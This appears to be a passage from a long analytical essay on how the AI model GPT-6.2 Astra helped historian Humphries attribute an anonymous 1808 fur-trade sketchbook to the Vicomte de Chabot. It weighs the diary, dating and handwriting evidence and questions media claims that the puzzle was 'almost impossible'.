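### The prediction and the diary

GPT-6.2 Astra found a reference to the Chabot diary, a manuscript in an archive, and predicted that the diary would prove its hypothesis if someone examined it. The model never saw the diary itself.

The prediction has some value as evidence because it could have failed. The diary might have placed Chabot in Quebec City on 8 June or on a different route, and the handwriting might have looked nothing like the captions. The model named Chabot before anyone involved in the test could check his whereabouts or the handwriting.

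The prediction was fairly safe, though. Any historian would first ask to see a travel diary by the leading candidate, and a detailed one was likely to settle the question either way. The model's identification of Chabot, based on a departure date and a matching route, was riskier.

Humphries ordered copies of the diary from the archives, as the model had recommended. He read the diary and compared it with the sketchbook, and the handwriting, dates and places matched. The 22 minutes do not include these steps. He started testing the model in late October and published his post on 24 November, so the whole process, including the wait for the copies, took about a month at most.

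Humphries found the sketchbook, chose the question, obtained the most important document and judged whether the handwriting matched. The model did the part in between, getting from the drawings to a candidate and from the candidate to a source that could confirm or rule him out. The subtitle of Humphries's post is therefore generous in describing the model as able to research open historical problems autonomously and "from end to end".

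Some of the human work was needed only because the diary was not online. The model had already checked hundreds of images of a handwritten ledger, so it might have been able to read much of the diary if Humphries could have supplied it at the start. Even then, someone would have had to ask an archive for copies. The model's answer remained probable until Humphries had read the diary.

Radar Digital reported in its headline that the model led a historian to an "unknown diary". The diary was new to Humphries, who expects it to interest historians of Canada and the fur trade, but Reboul and Zettek already knew of it.

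### The same question for Fable 5.2

Humphries repeated the experiment with Fable 5.2, a competing model from Anthropic. It also named Chabot as the probable maker, in about 35 minutes, but it did not find the diary.

The thirteen-minute difference means little, because each model was timed only once and a slow website or an unproductive line of search could explain it. The more important difference is that GPT-6.2 Astra found the diary and Fable 5.2 didn't, but one comparison can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would find it every time, or whether Fable 5.2 would find it on a second attempt.

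Language models sometimes invent plausible answers, so a single model's confident choice of an obscure viscount would deserve some suspicion. Here, two models from different companies both chose Chabot, and they would be unlikely to invent the same answer. However, both could search the same public records, so their agreement doesn't make the attribution twice as strong.

Like Zettek and Patterson, Fable 5.2 reached Chabot's name without the diary. With only its answer, Humphries would have had a plausible candidate but still needed a sample of Chabot's handwriting, which he might eventually have found by looking for the family's papers. GPT-6.2 Astra's answer identified the manuscript he needed to order.

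### Whether the answer was already online

Zettek and Patterson had identified Chabot about two years earlier, so the model might simply have picked up their answer, either from the text OpenAI used to train it or from the web during the 22 minutes.

Neither seems likely, because Zettek and Patterson had not put their findings online, according to Humphries. He could not have revealed the name in his prompt either, because he didn't know it.

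Nobody has pointed to an online post about the identification, but it is hard to be certain that none existed. A visitor might have photographed an exhibit label and posted the picture on social media, or someone who had heard about the research might have mentioned it in a forum, and Zettek and Patterson would not necessarily have known. Such a post would have been useful only if it connected Chabot's name with this sketchbook.

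The sources the model found are some further evidence that it did its own research. It might have gotten Chabot's name from a copied exhibit label, but the label probably wouldn't have led it to a footnote in a thesis about French exiles in Britain. This evidence is limited, because the model could have picked up the name somewhere and then looked for sources to support it. Its agreement with Fable 5.2 doesn't show that it did its own research, because both models could have found the answer if it had been online.

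The evidence needed to identify the sketchbook's maker was already public, and the model's contribution was to connect it. If someone found an earlier post naming Chabot, that contribution would look much smaller, but the case for Chabot would be just as strong because it rests on the diary.

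## Chabot, his diary and the evidence that he made the sketchbook

Chabot was 27 in the summer of 1808 and had spent more than half his life in exile. The outline of his career comes from the Library of Congress' *Marie Joseph Paul Yves Roch Gilbert du Motier, Marquis de Lafayette Papers* (1996), a guide to a microfilmed family archive that includes his journals from Canada.

### A French officer in the British Army

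Chabot was born in Paris on 7 October 1780. His father, the Comte de Jarnac, went to Ireland in 1789 to deal with a lawsuit and stayed after the French Revolution began. Chabot joined him in 1791. According to the guide, Chabot entered the king's horse guard in the British Army in about 1793, when he was 12 or 13. This may be right, because boys from noble families sometimes held military rank years before they were old enough to serve. His active career more likely began in 1799, when he was 18, since his surviving military papers start in that year.

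The year after the canoe journey, Chabot married Charlotte Isabella Fitzgerald. He fought Napoleon's forces in Spain and Portugal in 1811 and 1812, then retired to Dublin for medical reasons. In 1814 he went back to Paris, where he became an equerry to Louis Philippe, the future king. He was the king's aide-de-camp from 1830 until the revolution of 1848, and he died in July 1875, aged 94.

Chabot appears under different names in different records. The guide lists him as Louis Charles Guillaume, Comte de Jarnac, but in 1808 that title still belonged to his father, who died in 1813. Inventaire's *Philippe de Rohan-Chabot*, an entry on Chabot's son, gives Chabot's longer name, Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume, and his wife's name, Lady Isabelle Fitzgerald. It also gives him both titles, so the viscount and the count are the same man.

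The Library of Congress lists "Military service in Canada" for him in 1807–1808, so he was a serving officer at the time. His papers from those years include reports as well as letters and journals. War with the United States was possible, so the trip to Fort William could have had a military purpose. But he may have been on leave, and the reports may concern something else.

His background also explains why the caption on the drawing of Fort St. Joseph is in English, since he had lived in Ireland from about the age of ten and served in an English-speaking army. The labels make more sense too, because the garrison would probably have shown a fellow officer around.

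### The diary and the family papers

The Chabot diary has about 162 handwritten pages and describes life in Canada in detail. Radar Digital reports that the associated documents include letters, commercial records and information about the North West Company and the fur trade.

This material would be useful to historians even if Chabot had never drawn anything. Many accounts of the company come from men who worked for it and had little reason to describe things they saw every summer, whereas Chabot was new to all of it. He also travelled with McGillivray, who could show him more than most visitors saw, though as a guest of the company's director he may have heard mainly the company's side.

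The diary ended up among the papers of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution, because Chabot's daughter Olivia married Lafayette's grandson Jules de Lasteyrie in 1846. Lafayette's descendants lived at La Grange, his château east of Paris. Chabot's only son died in 1875, four months before his father, which may be why the family's papers went to Olivia's side.

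They stayed at La Grange until 1956, when Count René de Chambrun and his wife found them in a tower along with Lafayette's own papers. The Library of Congress had the archive of about 25,000 items filmed on 64 reels in 1995 and 1996. The list of contents has a single heading for Chabot, for military documents from 1799 to 1829 on reel 55, and the diary is probably there.

Cleveland State University keeps its copy of the film in the special collections of its Michael Schwartz Library, according to the university's *Marquis de Lafayette Papers 1757* (1997). Readers can also consult a copy at the Library of Congress in Washington. The originals belong to the Josée and René de Chambrun Foundation. The photographers left out some folders, so Cleveland State University refers anyone who needs the missing material to the foundation.

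The guide has mentioned Chabot's Canadian journals since 1996, but lists them under Jarnac in a collection named after Lafayette. It lists no sketchbook among his papers. If Chabot made the sketchbook, it became separated from the diary when he or his family gave it away.

### Could Chabot have been at the falls on 8 June?

The view of Chaudière Falls, dated 8 June, allows a simple test. Chabot left Montreal on 6 June and reached Fort St. Joseph on 18 June, so the trip took twelve days. The fort is roughly 600 miles from Montreal by water and the falls are roughly 120, or a fifth of the way. At a steady pace, the party would have covered that fifth in 2.4 days:

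12 days × (120 ÷ 600) = 2.4 days

Travelling for 2.4 days from the early morning of 6 June would have brought the party to the falls on the afternoon of 8 June, the date on the drawing. The distances are approximate, but an error of ten miles either way in the distance to the falls would change the arrival time by only about five hours, so the date would still be 8 June. The party then had ten days for the remaining 480 miles, or 48 miles a day, close to its average of 50 for the whole trip.

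No canoe kept a constant pace. A crew in a hurry could have reached the falls late on 7 June by covering about 70 miles a day, and a slow start could have delayed them until the 9th. The calculation therefore shows that the drawing's date fits Chabot comfortably, but a date one day earlier or later would have fitted him too.

The test rules out many other people. Someone who left Montreal in a light canoe in late May would have been far up the Ottawa or beyond it by 8 June, and someone who left on the 10th would not yet have reached the falls. But a passenger in a slower freight canoe that left a few days before Chabot could have seen the falls on the same day. At 24 miles a day, that canoe would not have reached Fort St. Joseph until around 28 June, so a dated drawing from Lake Huron or Lake Superior could distinguish that passenger from Chabot.

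Dates can't show whether the sketchbook's maker was Chabot or McGillivray, McKay or anyone else in his canoe. McGill's *Browse Fur Trade Fonds* describes Frobisher's diary for 1806 to 1810 as mostly a record of where he dined, so the diary may not name every passenger.

The Chabot diary allows a much better test than one departure date because it can be compared with the sketchbook's three dates and the order of its undated pages. Humphries made this comparison and found that the dates matched. Geekweek Interia's *Tajemniczy szkicownik sprzed lat. AI odkryła autora w zaledwie 22 minuty* (2026) reports his remark that Chabot was in the right places at the right times. This makes it very unlikely that the sketchbook records another canoe's journey, but any of the three named men could still have made the sketchbook.

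### The drawing of Newfoundland

The sketchbook was begun in March 1808 and opens with a picture of the Newfoundland shore, which is evidence against anyone who had spent the winter inland. This could also rule out Chabot. The Library of Congress dates his service in Canada to 1807–1808, and if he had been in Quebec or Montreal since the autumn of 1807, it is hard to see why he would have been on a ship off Newfoundland the following March.

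There are at least two ways to reconcile the dates. The army may have ordered him to Canada in 1807, but his ship didn't arrive until the next spring. Or he may have spent the winter in Halifax, which an archivist in 1996 would have counted as part of Canada, although Nova Scotia was a separate colony in 1808. A ship from Halifax to Quebec could pass between Cape Breton and Newfoundland, so he might have drawn the shore on that voyage.

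Several records could settle the matter. Chabot's military papers may include his orders, and the same archive has his father's letters to him from about 1793 to 1813. The records of Frobisher's dinners could also help. If they show Chabot dining in Montreal in January 1808, the Newfoundland drawing would be a serious problem for the attribution. If he first appears in April or May, that would support the attribution. Without a firm date for his arrival, the drawing is much better evidence against the wintering partners than for Chabot.

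### The handwriting

Handwriting can distinguish Chabot from McGillivray and McKay, which the dates can't. Humphries compared the diary with the sketchbook's captions and thought the two hands looked identical, but Geekweek Interia reports that he also said he was no expert on handwriting. The article wrongly attributes Reboul's thesis to Humphries, so its details need some caution, but a reporter would have had little reason to invent a remark that weakens the story.

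Humphries has read a great many fur-trade manuscripts, and a reader doesn't need forensic training to recognise the captions' unusual features, such as a d whose tail curls back over the whole word. The diary is also an especially good sample for comparison because it describes the same journey. It should contain many of the same place names, so a reader can compare whole words instead of single letters.

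Humphries ordered the diary because the model had named Chabot, so when he compared the writing, he already knew which answer would confirm the model's hypothesis. This weakens the comparison, because people who expect a match tend to notice similarities and excuse differences. To reduce this risk, someone could mix a page of the diary with pages by other travellers of the period and ask a specialist who doesn't know that Chabot is the candidate to pick the best match for the captions. The pages should include letters by McGillivray, the most important alternative in the canoe.

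Microfilm also limits the comparison, because it shows the shapes of letters but can't be used to examine the paper or test the ink. A specialist could do both with the originals at La Grange and Yale. Matching paper would slightly strengthen the case for Chabot, since he might have bought both books from the same stationer, but different paper wouldn't rule him out.

Even without these checks, the handwriting is strong evidence, because it is very unlikely that two people who were in the same places on the same days also shared such an unusual way of writing. However, only one historian has judged the handwriting "identical", and nobody has published a specialist's opinion.

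### The entry for 18 June

On 18 June 1808 Chabot recorded his arrival at Fort St. Joseph. According to Radar Digital, he then wrote "I made a sketch" and described the view of the fort that appears on folio 17r of the sketchbook.

This entry is better evidence than the dates because it shows that Chabot drew at the fort and gives the subject and viewpoint of his drawing. If someone else made the Yale drawing, two people sketched Fort St. Joseph from the same side in the same summer, and Chabot's version has since disappeared.

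Two artists could easily have chosen the same spot, because the fort stood at the tip of an island and canoes probably landed in only one or two places. At least one other visitor, Walsh, had painted the fort in 1804. But very few pictures of it exist, and a second artist working from the same viewpoint in 1808 would also need to have had handwriting identical or very close to Chabot's.

Radar Digital quotes the diary entry in English, which may be a translation. The Library of Congress lists the archive's language as French, but that label covers thousands of items, and Chabot knew both languages. The exact wording matters somewhat, because a French word such as *croquis* would mean a quick sketch, while *dessin* could mean a more finished drawing. A full transcription of the entry beside an image of folio 17r would let others judge how closely the description fits, including which buildings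 Chabot mentioned and where he was sitting.

Zettek, who found the diary separately, could also have compared this entry with the drawing, which had prompted his own research.

The diary entry directly covers only one of the 34 illustrated pages. For the rest, the case for Chabot depends on the captions and on the pictures being in one bound book that follows one journey. More entries about sketching would strengthen the case, especially one at Chaudière Falls on 8 June. A drawing of a place Chabot never visited would weaken it, or at least suggest that he had copied some of the pictures.

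### Other possible makers

The most plausible alternative is that one of Chabot's companions made the drawings. McGillivray, McKay or an unnamed passenger, such as a servant or another officer, would fit the itinerary about as well as Chabot. But if a companion also wrote the captions, the handwriting should not match Chabot's.

A companion could have made the drawings and given the book to Chabot, who then wrote the captions. That would explain both the handwriting and the dates. The entry for 18 June makes this less likely, because Chabot wrote that he had made a sketch himself. The entry does not rule out a few pages by a friend, since travellers sometimes drew in each other's albums. Someone who knows the period's watercolours could look for a change in technique partway through.

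The sketchbook might also be a copy. In the early nineteenth century, people often copied drawings they liked, and an officer's family might have wanted a clean version of his travel sketches. If Chabot copied his own rough sketches, he would still be the maker, but the book would date from after 1808 and some details could come from memory. If someone else copied his sketches, the captions would normally be in the copyist's hand.

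It is harder to rule out that a relative could have copied both the diary and the sketchbook, in which case the two would match each other without being in Chabot's handwriting. Copying was common in the families connected with La Grange. The Library of Congress guide lists several notebooks of letters that Lafayette's daughter Virginie copied. If a signed letter from Chabot's years in the British Army is in the same hand as the diary, he wrote the diary himself. Corrections made in the middle of a sentence would also suggest an original, because a copyist usually writes only the final version.

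The sketchbook is very unlikely to be a modern forgery. A forger who had read the diary would have wanted buyers to connect the sketchbook with a viscount to raise its price, but Yale bought it unsigned and catalogued it as anonymous.

None of these alternatives explains the evidence as simply as Chabot does. He was on the route at the right time, he recorded sketching the fort from the right viewpoint, and his diary appears to be in the same hand as the captions. Radar Digital reports that Humphries considers the question settled. That is reasonable for the drawing of the fort and probably for the rest of the book, although a specialist's opinion on the handwriting and a date for Chabot's arrival in Canada would strengthen the case.

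### Yale's catalogue

In late November 2026 Yale had not changed its catalogue. 凤凰网 reported that the university had taken no action, but this was only two days after Humphries's first post, so the report is little evidence of what Yale thinks of the case. Library staff would reasonably want to see the diary themselves before changing a record.

Cataloguers can enter a name as an attribution without treating the question as closed, and add a note on who proposed it and why. The sketchbook's note could cite the entry for 18 June and credit Zettek and Patterson. Yale should also include both of the maker's titles, because a historian of the fur trade would look for the Vicomte de Chabot, but the Library of Congress indexes him as the Comte de Jarnac.

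## Was the identification "almost impossible"?

Three of the four known attempts to name the sketchbook's maker identified Chabot. Humphries did not find the name on his own, but Zettek and Patterson did, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 did later. That is a good record for a puzzle described in a headline as "almost impossible". The true success rate could be lower, because other people may have tried and given up without telling anyone.

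### Where the phrase came from

The earliest known use of "almost impossible" about the sketchbook is in Nield's TechRadar headline of 25 November 2026, which attributes the phrase to unnamed "experts". TechRadar's second headline for the article instead quotes the words "significant historical discovery", which Humphries had used in his post the day before. "Almost impossible" may therefore be a loose version of something he wrote too. He was also the only expert who had publicly said he had tried to identify the maker.

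Humphries's post made two separate claims about difficulty. He wrote that he had given the model "what I thought would be an impossible task", which was a guess about what the model could do, and that a human would be unlikely to replicate what it did. The headline does not distinguish between them, and most readers would take it to mean that experts had thought nobody could solve the puzzle.

The claim about humans is ambiguous. If "what it did" includes finishing in 22 minutes, Humphries was almost certainly right. If it means getting from the drawings to Chabot's name, Zettek and Patterson had already done it.

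A day later, Humphries made a more modest claim that is much easier to defend. According to 凤凰网, he told Business Insider by phone that a person could carry out the same investigation, but that it would take a very long time and probably no one would be willing to spend year after year on it.

The stronger claim came back as the story spread. Humphries told TechCrunch that historians of Canada and the fur trade would never read the thesis that led the model to the Chabot diary, and Ammon News reprinted the interview as *OpenAI’s latest model cracked a historical mystery*. On 1 December, Punto Informatico's *GPT 6.2 Astra risolve un mistero storico in 20 minuti* said that no human colleague would have taken the model's route and that nobody had been able to name the person who filled the book. Zettek and Patterson had been able to name that person for about two years, though Humphries did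 not make that public until 7 December.

### Why it looked so hard

The sketchbook contains few clues to its maker, since it has no signature, short captions and only three dates. Radar Digital adds that the identification was especially difficult because thousands of people travelled the same route. But most of them were voyageurs who could not have written the captions, so there were fewer candidates than that number suggests.

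The hundreds of names in the records are a more serious obstacle. Humphries did not say how long each one would take to check, but a rough calculation shows why he talked about years. Suppose there were 300 names and each took two hours:

300 names × 2 hours = 600 hours

A researcher working full time could finish in 15 weeks. A professor with four free hours a week would need almost three years, and might find at the end that the maker wasn't on the list. Both figures are guesses, and some names would take minutes while others took days. But they show how hardly anyone might finish a job that one person could do.

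The evidence was also split between two fields that rarely overlap, the history of the fur trade and the history of French exiles in Britain. Humphries told TechCrunch that the model was able to "triangulate" between them. He said it could search large, seemingly unconnected collections beyond what he would expect of a human historian.

The best argument that the identification was hard is that the answer was in a thesis that looks irrelevant. Historians don't have time to read everything, so they usually do well to choose partly by guessing what will be relevant, but that can lead them to skip a thesis like this one. Humphries's own failure is good evidence of this, since he knew the period well.

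### Why it was easier than it looked

The dated drawing of Chaudière Falls points to the first week of June, and one entry in Frobisher's diary gives three names for that week. A researcher could therefore check those three people instead of going through the records name by name. At two hours each, this would take less than a day's work.

The researcher would have had to think of that diary first, and other diaries from the same summer might have yielded nothing. Still, Frobisher was one of the best-known merchants in the Montreal trade, and a fur-trade historian would be much more likely to look at his papers than a thesis on French exiles. Finding Chabot's name was therefore probably easier than finding his diary. The results fit this, since three of the four attempts found the name but only two, Zettek's and GPT-6.2 Astra's, also found the diary.

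Someone who already had Chabot's name could also have traced his diary through the Library of Congress guide to the Lafayette papers.

Two months before Humphries's post, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, listed the questions he would ask to tell whether a historical problem suits current AI models:

- Have experts already identified it as a problem that needs solving?
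- Is the necessary data fully digitised and accessible?
- Does it suit the models' uneven strengths, such as working in several languages or searching across subfields?
- Would writing custom code help to solve it?
- Can someone clearly prove or disprove a proposed answer?

Breen considered the last question the most important. He was not writing about the sketchbook, so he could not have chosen the list to fit it.

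The sketchbook case does well on most of these. Humphries had already identified the problem, and the search crossed subfields that human specialists tend to keep separate. Custom code was probably not needed. The data is the weakest point, because the sketchbook and the thesis were online but the Chabot diary was on microfilm. The case does very well on the last question for a historical problem, because the diary could either confirm Chabot as the maker or rule him out.

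By Breen's criteria, Humphries had picked a problem that suited the model unusually well, although he expected it to fail. He may have judged the difficulty by how long he had struggled himself. That was a poor guide because the amount of unpromising material to search had held him back, and software can get through such material quickly.

The model's other results support this. According to Ammon News, Humphries asked it about other sources from the fur-trade period, and for some it gave only qualified guesses about the author. The sketchbook was the success among several attempts, so it was probably one of the easier problems he tried, at least for the model. It would help to know how many other sources he tried and whether any of the guesses were right.

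Zettek and Patterson's discovery is the most direct evidence that people could solve the problem, though it does not show that the problem was easy. They worked at the place the artist had travelled to and had an exhibit to prepare, so they had more relevant knowledge and a better reason to persist than almost anyone else. But two people at a regional museum found the answer within two years of receiving one drawing, so "almost impossible" is an overstatement.

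### The claim that the mystery lasted two centuries

Many reports said that the model had solved a mystery more than 200 years old. Zazoom's *L’intelligenza artificiale risolve in 22 minuti un mistero storico* (2026) says it had been open for over two centuries. *GPT-6.2 Astra ha risolto in 22 minuti un mistero storico* (Tonto Brass, 2026), a short post on the Italian site Hookii, says it had lasted two centuries, and Radar Digital writes that it had "resisted" for that long.

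The sketchbook is certainly that old, as 218 years passed between the journey and Humphries's first post. But there is no record of anyone trying to identify its maker before 2022, so most of that time is not evidence that the task was hard. If Chabot was the maker, he was alive for the first 67 of those years and could have told anyone who asked. His family and friends may also have known.

The sketchbook was in private hands for decades before Yale bought it in 2020 or early 2021. An owner or bookseller may have wondered who made it, and may even have searched seriously for the answer. Scholars could not easily have investigated it themselves, because they would have had to learn that the book existed and then persuade the owner to show it to them.

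Most researchers could not have seen the Chabot diary either until the family archive was on microfilm in the mid-1990s. A historian who somehow saw the sketchbook in 1950 could have found Chabot's name in Frobisher's diary, but would have struggled to check it against Chabot's own account. Scholars could not easily have compared the sketchbook with Chabot's diary before Yale's purchase.

The documented search took two to three years, roughly 1 per cent of the time given in the headlines. Humphries began it in 2022, and Zettek and Patterson had the name by about the end of 2024. Only these three people are known to have worked on it.

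### Missing, scattered and neglected evidence

A historical question can be hard because the evidence no longer exists. If Frobisher had not written down who left Montreal, and Chabot's papers had burned, the sketchbook might have stayed anonymous for good, and faster reading or a larger budget would not have helped. The book's ownership before 2020 may be such a question, if earlier owners kept no receipts or letters about it.

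In other cases the evidence survives but is scattered among places that few people would think to connect. Such a question can be extremely slow to answer, but more searching improves the odds, and so does asking someone from another field. A researcher often can't tell in advance whether the evidence is scattered or lost. Humphries couldn't have known in October 2026 that a diary by the artist survived, so it was reasonable for him to expect the task to be impossible.

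A question can also stay unanswered, even if it isn't hard, because few people have a reason to work on it. Humphries told TechCrunch that identifying Chabot and finding his journals would be a significant discovery for a historian, but probably not a career-making one. A scholar who expected the work to take three years of spare time, with no guarantee of success, could reasonably have chosen another project.

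The sketchbook's evidence was scattered, and few people had a reason to look for it. Humphries was interested enough to spend many hours on the question and still did not find the name, so the scattering was the bigger obstacle for him. Lack of interest better explains why so few others tried. Zettek and Patterson had a practical reason to try, and they succeeded even though the evidence was scattered.

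Since the evidence existed, "laborious" would be a more accurate description than "almost impossible". It would also credit the model for what it did best, which was to shorten the search. When a search takes 22 minutes, it hardly matters whether a find would make someone's career, and a historian can ask about dozens of minor manuscripts even if most of the answers are useless. A person would still need to check each promising answer, so the checking could become the slow part.

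### How OpenAI and historians reacted

According to 凤凰网, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared Humphries's post and praised the model for solving what he considered a major historical mystery. People in the technology industry replied on X with congratulations and amazement. Brockman's praise is weak evidence of how hard the problem was, because his company makes the model and he is not a historian.

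Historians were calmer. They asked Humphries how he had done the research, and some joked that "Chabot" sounds like "chatbot", a pun Humphries admitted in December he had missed. 凤凰网 contrasts their reaction with the stronger feelings of mathematicians, whose field AI had changed much more by then. It also notes that a little-known sketchbook is far less important than the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that AI had helped prove that month.

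Some historians also pointed out that a person could have made the identification, as Humphries himself had said. Others doubted that the case was typical of historians' work. Neither 凤凰网 nor Humphries names these critics, so it is hard to tell how many there were or whether they worked on similar problems.

Humphries took the second objection seriously in his December post, because an unusual case would be weak evidence about the future of the profession. He replied in part that Zettek had been doing the same work as a professional. He also compared the criticism with earlier doubts in mathematics and software. When AI first solved some of the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, many mathematicians said that professionals did not really study problems of that kind. Many software engineers thought AI would only be good at routine code. In both fields, AI went on to do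 much harder work.

This is a good reason not to assume that AI will stop at naming artists, but it is a weaker answer to the objection. Identifying the sketchbook's maker could be untypical historical work even if AI later does the typical kind well. Humphries acknowledges that progress in mathematics and coding may not carry over to the humanities. One possible reason is that a computer can check a formal proof, while he had to order copies of a diary and compare the handwriting himself.

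Humphries and his critics may disagree less than the exchange suggests. He told TechCrunch that models are not ready for high-level historical interpretation, partly because the readers of such work are human. Identifying a maker is part of historical research, but many historians spend more time explaining why things happened, and those explanations are usually harder to confirm than a name.

The subtitle of his December post goes further, describing AI agents that "can do years of work in a few minutes". For the sketchbook, the two times aren't directly comparable. Zettek and Patterson may have spent far fewer hours on it than "years" suggests, and the model's 22 minutes don't include the work that followed. Humphries said the write-up alone took him about three full working days, which is roughly 65 times as long as the model's search, assuming eight-hour days.

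Humphries told Business Insider that he was more ambivalent about the technology than people assume and does not use it to write. He employs as many graduate students as before, and says they now spend more time analysing sources and less transcribing them. He expects to be writing books in five years because people will want to read them, though he added that many mathematicians might have felt the same about their own field a year earlier.
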